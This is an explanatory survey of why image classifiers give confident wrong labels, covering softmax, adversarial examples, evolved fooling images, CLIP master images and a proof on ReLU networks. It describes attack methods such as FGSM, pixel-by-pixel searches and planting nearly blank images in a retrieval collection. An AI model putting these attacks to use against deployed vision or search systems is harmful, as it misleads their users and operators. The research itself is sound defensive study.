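# Confident errors of image classifiers on unfamiliar images, and the limits of adversarial training

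## How an image classifier arrives at a label and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The classifier also returns a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence, which many users read as the chance that the label is right. Good networks are usually right on photographs that resemble their training data. But they can also give near-certain labels to images that people see as static or abstract texture, and a change too small to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on images altered to make it fail, reduces errors from such small changes, but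 mostly for images and alterations like those used in the training.

### Images as points

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Those numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Networks for larger photographs usually take 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Researchers often divide every number by 255, so that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and every possible image is a point in a cube with sides of length one.

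Most images in the cube show nothing a person would recognise. With 256 levels per coordinate, the cube holds 256^3,072 small images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and picking coordinates at random almost always gives coloured static. Distance in the cube is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Li and colleagues show a photograph with three altered copies (one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel, one tinted) that are all equally far from the original.

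Most of the experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour at 32 by 32 pixels, of ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version for the annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and other search engines, plus 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images.

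### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the logits are Wx + b: each class has one weight for every coordinate of the image x, and the program multiplies, adds up, and adds a constant. A deep network puts many other layers in front of this step but ends in the same way. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

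$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence, here and in most of the literature, means the largest of these probabilities. Li and colleagues work through a photograph of a cat and a network with three classes:

| Class | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

So the label is "car", with a confidence of 0.87, and it is wrong.

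Training is supposed to fix that. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, in this case −ln 0.13 = 2.04. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly averages the loss over many training images and changes the weights slightly to lower it. An untrained ten-class network has roughly equal logits, so its loss starts at about ln 10, or 2.3. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, but never reaches it, because the exponentials of the other logits are never exactly zero. Widening the gap between the correct logit and the others therefore always lowers the loss further, even on images that the network already labels correctly, so high confidence is the normal result of training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort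 and Ganguli, 2026) reports that standard networks often reach 95% confidence or more on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 60% to 70% for networks built to resist attack.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the table gives −6.8, −4.9 and −11.7 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weak evidence for every class can therefore give the same 0.87 as strong evidence. The ratio between two classes' probabilities also grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. Doubling the original logits widens the gap between car and cat from 1.9 to 3.8 and raises the confidence from 0.87 to 0.98. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes softmax's frequent high confidence to this fast growth.

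### An image of nothing

Suppose the input to a linear classifier is completely black, so that every coordinate is zero. Then Wx is zero and the logits are just the constants b. Softmax still returns probabilities that sum to one, because dividing by the total guarantees this for any logits. The classifier has no label for "none of these". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network for cats and dogs that has to label a picture of a cactus as one or the other. Researchers call this the closed-world assumption. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the softmax layer as dividing the whole input space, including unknown regions, among a fixed number of classes.

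Requiring the probabilities to sum to one forces the classifier to favor some label, or tie between several, but it doesn't force high confidence. A cat-or-dog classifier could give an image of a cactus 0.5 for each. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) attributes highly confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs to the closed-world assumption. That is partly right, but an older experiment suggests that most of the problem comes from the logits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. It gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. When they replaced softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which need not sum to one, the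 share of mistakes fell to 68%, but the average confidence on them was still 87.9%.

Confidence can still help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, even when its value is too high to take at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the confidences that networks gave to their own test images with those they gave to images from elsewhere. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, which were outside its ten classes. But when a randomly chosen test image that the network labelled correctly is compared with a random scene photograph, the test image has the higher confidence about 95% of the time. For an MNIST network and images of printed letters, the corresponding figure was 85%, although the network's confidence on the letters averaged 92%. The unfamiliar images in these tests were noise or came from existing datasets, however, and nobody had searched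 for images that would receive high confidence.

### What a test score covers

The training distribution is the source and sampling process that produced the training images. Researchers estimate how well a network will do on new images by keeping some labelled images out of training and counting how many of those it classifies correctly. Li and colleagues advise splitting the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set to run once at the very end. The ImageNet organisers gathered extra images by the same method as the training images and divided them at random between the validation and test sets.

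*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reasoning from such a test to a claim about the network. Nobody can measure the network's error rate over the whole distribution of images, D, so researchers estimate it from a test set drawn from D. With 10,000 images, the random error of that estimate is at most about one percentage point either way. According to the paper, this step "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". It is statistically sound as long as nobody has tuned the network to the test set and the next image also comes from D.

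An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or process than the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, an X-ray or an image of static would be OOD. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) formally defines an input as novel if the probability of drawing it as a training example is close to zero. This definition is hard to apply because no one can state the probability of drawing a given photograph. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that researchers typically lack a precise definition of the distributions they compare. In practice, people call an image OOD based on what they know about its source.

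### Three failures that get mixed up

A fooling image is one that people do not recognise as any class but that a network labels with high confidence. No available label is right for it, so accuracy is meaningless and the error is entirely in the confidence. The noise images of Goodfellow and colleagues, which they call by an older name, "rubbish class" examples, are fooling images when the network's confidence is high. Other researchers have produced more elaborate ones by deliberate search.

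An adversarial example is a normal image, usually one the network labels correctly, that someone has altered slightly so that the network's label changes. People still see the same object, so the correct label stays the same.

Ordinary, unaltered photographs also cause errors when they come from a source that differs a little from the training distribution, a difference called distribution shift. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, using the original labelling instructions. The accuracy of the best network they tried fell from 83% on the original test set to 72% on the new one, whose photographs human annotators had matched to their labels.

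The literature does not always distinguish these failures. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists small perturbations, evolved patterns and familiar objects in unusual poses together, as ways of crafting OOD inputs with high softmax confidence. This grouping suits the paper's purpose but is risky for judging a remedy, because each failure needs its own measurement: confidence on images of nothing, accuracy under attack, or accuracy on a new set of photographs. A network can improve on one of these measures while the others stay the same.

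### How small is a small change?

A norm makes "slightly" precise by expressing the size of a change to an image as a single number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. Salvatore and colleagues formulate an attack on an image x with correct class c* as a search for a change δ such that the network labels x + δ as something other than c*, while the norm of δ stays at or below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255.

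For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, this budget lets an attacker set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 192 to 208. Most people would call all of these colors the same purple. But the attacker can change every pixel at once, each in its own direction. If all 3,072 coordinates move by the full eight steps, the L2 distance is about 1.74.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Checking every possible change is infeasible, since 17 possible values for each coordinate give about 10^3,780 images around a single original. Researchers instead run several strong attacks and count the images that the network labels correctly under all of them. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because someone may find a better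 attack later.

The size of a reasonable budget depends on the dataset, and a robust accuracy means almost nothing without its norm and budget. An ordinary image file cannot record a change smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to anything finer. On MNIST they allowed changes of 0.25, about 64 of the 255 steps, because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits.

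### How adversarial examples came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will also correctly label images very close to it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, that made the network label x + r as l while keeping every coordinate of x + r between 0 and 1.

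The exact answer is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimisation algorithm to minimise the sum of two terms, a constant c times the size of the change r and the network's loss for the label l on the altered image. They varied c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

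It worked on every sample they tried, in every network. Their best-known pictures show a series of altered, visibly unrelated photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as the paper defines it for its MNIST runs, the change is less than two steps on the 255-step range of pixel values.

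A classifier's accuracy depends far more on the direction of a change to the image than on the size of the change. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, and the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

They also tested whether the altered images worked only because of a quirk of one particular network. They split the MNIST training set into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and passed adversarial examples made for one network to the others. Examples made for the first network caused an error rate of 26.2% in the other network trained on that half, but only 5.9% in the network trained on the second half, not far above the 2.4% caused by random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the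 changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for random noise of that size stayed below 3%. The errors did carry over, but only modestly between networks with no training images in common until the changes were enlarged. These were also small networks trained on an easy dataset.

In the same paper they mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, an early form of adversarial training, and got its test error below 1.2%. Neural networks are still vulnerable after a decade of such efforts. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues judged them to be "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

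## Search experiments that produced unrecognisable images with confident labels

Goodfellow and colleagues fed their MNIST network randomly generated noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead used a computer search to find images that a network would label as confidently as possible. They had hoped for recognisable pictures of the network's classes, but the search mostly produced static and abstract patterns, which the networks labelled with near-certainty.

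The experiments used two pretrained networks and did not change their weights. One was LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits. The other was AlexNet, which misclassified 42.6% of ImageNet photographs, an error rate that was respectable at the time but is poor now.

### Breeding images

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them, and discards the copies that score badly. Here the candidates were images and the score was the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a newer algorithm that searches for images in all the classes at once, whereas a traditional one would have searched one class at a time.

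MAP-Elites keeps an archive with one slot per class, so 1,000 slots for ImageNet. Each slot holds the image that has received the highest probability for that class so far. The program copies a random image from the archive, makes random changes to the copy, and runs it through the network, which gives it a probability for each class. The copy takes every slot where its probability is higher than that of the stored image. Suppose the program alters the image in the "starfish" slot and the network gives the copy 0.31 for "jellyfish", where the previous best was 0.24. The copy takes the jellyfish slot, and the original stays in the starfish slot. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes this as using the network's outputs to partition the search space into bins, and notes that researchers have since used the same method to evolve 3D objects.

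The program only needs to submit images and read the probabilities, which anyone with access to the classifier's outputs can do without seeing the weights.

The way the program stores an image affects what the search can find, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways. In the direct encoding, the program stores every pixel separately, as one number for MNIST and three for ImageNet, and starts from random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in each copy, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers change independently, the resulting images look like static.

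The second encoding stores a small formula for drawing the image, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). It takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. The formula chains together simple functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, and the random changes add functions, rewire them or alter their weights. A bell curve applied to x gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so the picture is symmetrical. A sine wave applied to y repeats from top to bottom. The pictures therefore have stripes, grids and smooth shapes, and one random change can alter the whole picture because the same formula draws every pixel.

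CPPNs can produce recognisable images. On the website Picbreeder, people had bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for such an image was often related to the name its breeder had given it. The encoding therefore does not explain why the automatic search produced abstract patterns.

### Digits, then photographs

On MNIST, every run with direct encoding took under 50 generations to produce an image for each digit that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both direct and CPPN encodings. The CPPN images would not pass for handwriting, but they had some structure. Images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

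Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST was too small a dataset and that a network trained on 1.3 million photographs would be harder to fool. It was harder to fool with direct encoding, which reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in a quarter as many generations.

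For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% on photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. The typical CPPN image therefore received about as much confidence as a correctly labelled photograph, and no confidence threshold would have separated the two.

The search had difficulty producing images with confident labels for about 130 neighbouring classes of dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that ImageNet has many breeds, so the network was trained on far more images of dogs and cats than of, for example, cars, and may have learned them better. Larger datasets would then reduce the problem. The second is that softmax probabilities must sum to one. An image that looks somewhat like a Japanese spaniel also looks somewhat like a Blenheim spaniel,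 so neither breed's probability can get close to 1. The network may still give dogs as a whole just as high a probability as it gives other classes, but divide it among the breeds. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog breeds would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Stitching without a baseball

Many of the CPPN images do contain something of their class, once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues think that a person who had not been told the label would not guess it, though they tested no viewers. (The pictures did well with one audience: a juried student art exhibition accepted a selection of them and gave it an award.)

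"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" suggests that the network has learned discriminative features, which are those that distinguish one class from the other 999. If red stitching on white appears in photographs of baseballs and almost nowhere else in the training set, the network can identify a baseball by the stitching alone, and training never penalises it for ignoring the rest of the ball. The search therefore only has to produce the stitching to get a confident "baseball" label.

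The patterns often repeat, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the network's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised it, even where no real object has that many. A network that had learned the overall shape of a remote control should lose confidence when the image has far too many buttons. This is decent evidence that local parts affect the network's confidence more than their arrangement does, but the drops were small and came from manual edits to selected images, tested on one old network. It doesn't show that the network ignored shape altogether.

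The archive also contained similar images for related classes. Within one run, three kinds of lizard shared one type of image and three kinds of small fluffy dog shared another, because a good image for one class soon spread to the slots for related classes. Separate runs produced different lizard patterns, so each class had more than one kind of fooling image. Overall, the search filled the 1,000 slots with very different images, although the small changes Szegedy and colleagues had needed to switch a label suggested that near-copies of one picture could have filled them all.

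### Following the gradient

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent instead of evolution. This method applies the calculus used to adjust weights in training to the pixels instead, calculating whether raising each pixel value would raise the probability of a chosen class. The program then moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats. The search started from the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise and put no limit on how far the image could change, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change to a photograph.

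For the 20 example classes shown, the procedure quickly reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at each step, which discourages extreme colours, produced more recognisable features, and confidence averaged 98.6%. Stronger blurring made some pictures even clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. The most recognisable images did not have the highest scores, though some loss of confidence is unsurprising because the program was then optimising for two goals at once.

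Gradient ascent requires the network's weights, which evolution does not, but it is much faster because every step uses information about every pixel.

### Whether a second network agrees

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their images, like the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues, would fool a separately trained network. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that two ImageNet networks differing only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the CPPN images. Random agreement would be about one in a thousand. For two MNIST networks, the figure was 46.0%.

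The labels transferred between networks much better than the confidence did. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images, compared with 27.3% of the MNIST images. When the two ImageNet networks agreed on the label, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases. So the images seem to contain features that both networks use, but also to be partly tuned to the network used in the search.

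Networks with different architectures trained on the same photographs gave the same label less often. AlexNet matched the label of GoogLeNet, a deeper network, on 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet.

An obvious defence is to average the outputs of several networks. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search against the average of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, they had images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%, so none of the three networks can have been below 70% on those images. The median confidence over all classes was 65.2%. The ensemble was harder to fool than AlexNet alone, but it wasn't very diverse, since CaffeNet is a slight variation on AlexNet.

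*Capture the Bot* (Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) later used all three construction methods to make images that would mislead programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The researchers didn't know which network a bot would use, so they optimised each image against several at once. The CPPN images fooled many networks and survived common image processing. Directly encoded images failed for some classes and lost their effect after resizing or blurring. Gradient ascent produced images that got confidence above 99% on most of the networks used to make them but worked poorly on others, and enlarging an image from 224 to 299 pixels a side was enough to remove the effect. These results fit the idea that the patterned CPPN images carry features many networks respond to, while the noise-like ones depend on the exact numbers in a particular network.

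### Finding such images is not the same as meeting them

These experiments show that a simple program can find unrecognisable images that a network labels with high confidence. A high softmax confidence therefore does not guarantee that an image resembles the training data. One counterexample per network is enough to establish this, and Nguyen and colleagues found hundreds.

The search experiments don't measure how often a classifier in ordinary use would meet an unrecognisable image that it labels confidently. Each score in the archive is the highest for its class in a search through about two million images, most of them descended from earlier top-scoring images. Photographs taken in ordinary use aren't selected for high confidence in this way. The unrecognisable images could therefore be extremely rare, even though the median of the 1,000 top scores is 88.11%. Estimating their frequency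 would require a sample of the images that the system actually receives, or at least a measurement of the high-confidence region. This region is the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with confidence above a chosen threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues set at 0.9.

However, the rarity of these images gives little protection against an attacker who can submit images to the classifier and use its scores to search for them. Nguyen and colleagues mention attacks on face recognition at a security camera and background patterns that mislead an image search engine.

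### Newer classifiers and longer searches

AlexNet is now outdated, so it matters whether later networks behave the same way. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, then ran them on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. They first used the 2014 settings and then a longer search with 50,000 images per class. They also tried a much simpler method, called SPOOF, which starts with a black image. At each step, it replaces one random colour value of a random pixel with a new random value and keeps the change if the confidence for the target class rises. It repeats this step 50,000 times.

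Median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in per cent:

| Search | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| CPPN, longer | 50,000 | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| Direct, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Direct, longer | 50,000 | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

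The AlexNet figures for the 2014 settings are close to the originals, so the result replicates. With about six times as many tries, the median confidence for static (direct encoding) on AlexNet rises from 26% to 99.9%, slightly above the CPPN figure. In 2014, direct encoding had seemed unable to fool an ImageNet network for most classes, which suggested that patterns were necessary, but the original search had stopped too early. The same caution applies to any claim that a network resists fooling because a search failed.

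ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static and with SPOOF, which raised its median confidence to 95% after 13,700 tries. On CPPN images it was about as vulnerable as AlexNet. Using a transformer therefore didn't fix the problem, but comparing one transformer with two convolutional networks can't show that the architecture is responsible, because the networks may also differ in their training. AlexNet's mean confidence on SPOOF images was 75%, well below its median of 97%, so a minority of classes stayed difficult.

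What the SPOOF images contain is perhaps the most striking part. The method changed between 1.3% and 3.6% of the pixels, by the median, and left the rest black. It's hard to find the stitching of a baseball in a scatter of coloured dots, so the account in terms of recognisable parts, plausible for the CPPN images, doesn't obviously extend to these. (Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks on fooling images, as Nguyen and colleagues had, with limited success.)

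In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) produced unrecognisable images by starting with photographs that the network labelled correctly and changing each by at least a set amount while keeping the label the same. On CIFAR-10, the changes reached an L2 distance of about 16, roughly nine times the maximum possible when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255. The altered photographs looked like coloured noise, but the network still gave them their original labels with close to 100% confidence. A second network, trained separately, labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered images correctly, so some of them must have retained traces of the object.

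In Borji's experiments, about 97% of altered MNIST images kept their label on a second network, compared with about 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet photographs. None of the most heavily altered ImageNet photographs kept theirs. The features that remain in complex images after heavy alteration are mostly specific to one network.

### Models that compare images with text

Many current systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 would mean the vectors point the same way, but even a well-chosen caption typically scores about 0.3. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a caption for each class and picks the class whose caption scores highest. These scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be compared with the softmax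 confidences above.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that would score well on many captions at once. Their search maximised the lowest score among all the target captions, so that an image could not succeed by matching a few of them very well. They tried three routes:

- Gradient ascent from random noise.
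- An evolutionary search that needs no access to the weights. Searching all the pixels this way would be impractical, so it searched the 7,056 numbers from which an image generator's decoder draws a picture.
- Gradient ascent from an existing picture, with each pixel value allowed to move by at most 15 of the 255 steps.

One experiment used the titles of ten famous paintings as targets. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The image made from noise scored at least 0.54 on all ten titles, and the altered picture at least 0.45. The evolved image scored 0.32 to 0.38, only slightly above the paintings. For 25 ImageNet classes, a single image made from noise outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes, and the evolved one outscored 97.92%. On the other 975 classes, whose captions were not used in the search, the three images still outscored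 between 74% and 89% of the real photographs.

This failure differs from the one Nguyen and colleagues found. The master image scores about 0.54 on all ten titles, so a softmax over those titles would probably give each one a low probability. The image causes errors in retrieval, where a system ranks many images against one caption and places the master image first, ahead of the real Mona Lisa.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image vectors and text vectors to occupy separate regions. The gap limits how close photographs can get to their captions, which leaves room for images that aren't photographs to get closer. To test this, they moved the two sets of vectors part of the way towards each other. The image made from noise then outscored 3.2% of the real photographs, down from 99.92%. Almost any change to a model might disable images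 tuned to the old version, so a fairer test is to search again on the altered model. The new images from the three routes outscored 63%, 39% and 45% of photographs, which suggests that narrowing the gap helps but leaves much of the weakness unexplained. Researchers also disagree about where the gap comes from, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says there is still no mechanistic account.

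Searches also succeeded on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models similar to CLIP, and to a lesser degree on a version of CLIP that uses a ResNet instead of a transformer.

In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) adapted their pixel-by-pixel search from SPOOF to such models. They started with a white image and kept any change that raised its score for one chosen ImageNet caption. After 50,000 tries, they had changed only about 440 of the 150,528 numbers in the image. CLIP scored the result at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. For 94.1% of the classes, CLIP also misclassified the image as intended, ranking the chosen caption first among all 1,000. On DINOv3, a 2025 model trained on images without any text, the intended class came first 85.8% of the time. With the same number of tries, the rate was 72.5% on the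 larger version of DINOv3 and 96.5% on the smaller one.

The 2026 paper also includes the comparison that the 2014 experiments lacked. When Gupta and colleagues changed the same number of values at random, without any search, the models ranked the intended class first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Only a very small fraction of nearly blank images fool these models, and the search finds them.

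These images are also fragile. Those made for one version of CLIP succeeded 1.1% of the time on another version that divides the picture into larger patches. JPEG compression cut the success rate on CLIP from 94% to 14%, and trimming the edges cut it to 5%. The search failed when it started from random noise instead of a white image, but given the AlexNet result, this may not mean that there were no such images to find.

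The fragility of these images offers little protection when a system stores images unaltered and always uses the same model. Gupta and colleagues added 1,000 of their nearly blank images, one per class, to a collection of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They then used CLIP to search the collection for each class by name, and the nearly blank image made for that class was the top result 32.1% of the time.

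## Mathematical accounts of high confidence far from the training data

Searches for fooling images have succeeded on small and large networks, and on convolutional networks and transformers, so the cause is probably something they share. The simplest candidate is the weighted sum, which all of them use in layer after layer.

### Many small changes that add up

If w is the list of a class's weights in a linear classifier, adding a change η to the image x moves that class's logit by w · η. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how far an attacker can move it when no coordinate may change by more than ε. The attacker should raise every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and lower every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Every term of the sum is then positive, so nothing cancels:

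$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here n is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute weight.

For a CIFAR-10 image, if the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, a change aligned with the weights raises the logit by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the other logits stay the same, this raises the class's probability from 0.50 to 0.72. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or only about 0.017 if all the weights are equally large. The aligned change therefore shifts the logit √n times as far, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found networks so much more sensitive to the direction of a change than to its size.

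Deep networks are not linear. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers favour components that behave almost linearly, because they are easy to train, and that the same recipe should therefore work on a deep network if the gradient of the loss J takes the place of the weights:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimisation for each one. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels.

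The argument also covers images that resemble nothing in the training set. Since w · x grows with the length of x, a linear model gives its most extreme logits far from the data. The shallow MNIST classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 59.8% of random noise images, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. A convolutional CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above 0.5 on 93.4% of noise images. About half of those confident labels were "frog", and none were "airplane" or "ship". Goodfellow and colleagues also added a single gradient step to the noise to produce a chosen class, which worked on 75.3% of tries on average. They considered the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues more elaborate than necessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. However, the noise Goodfellow and colleagues used had a standard deviation of 1, and on MNIST about two thirds of such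 values fall outside the 0 to 1 range of real pixel values.

### Is the path to an adversarial example straight?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides image space into many regions and is exactly linear, apart from added constants, within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every boundary between regions along a given line, and applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM counterpart.

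The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas it would lie entirely in one region if the linear account held strictly. The account could still have held approximately if the regions had similar slopes, but the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients further along the line by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the account's basic assumption is false, and they are right about the strict version, which requires a constant slope. The weaker claim, that thousands of small aligned changes add up, still holds. An attack only needs the slope to point the right way on average along the path, and the error rates under FGSM show that it often does. There is also some evidence that deep networks share a linear component. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep MNIST network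 and tested a shallow softmax classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time.

Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer boundaries along the lines that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined, so they were more linear around the test images. This is compatible with the linearity explanation because the shift εmn also depends on the slope m, and a function that is linear and nearly flat is hard to attack. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a single linear layer cannot be flat around every training image and still give the images different labels, but a deep network can.

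### Confidence along a ray

The linear account explains why logits can get large but does not prove that they will. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) gave a proof for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

For any image, each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero). While the on/off pattern stays the same, the network is an affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights per class. The images that share a pattern lie in a polytope, a flat-sided region like a polygon but in many dimensions. The number of patterns is finite, so the number of regions is too. Networks with convolutions, skip connections, average pooling or max pooling are also piecewise affine in this way.

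Theorem 3.1 of the paper runs as follows. Let the network have regions Q₁ to Q_R, with f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ on region Q_l, and suppose that no Vˡ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number α brings the classifier's confidence as close to 1 as desired. The exceptions form a set with zero volume, such as inputs where two classes tie exactly.

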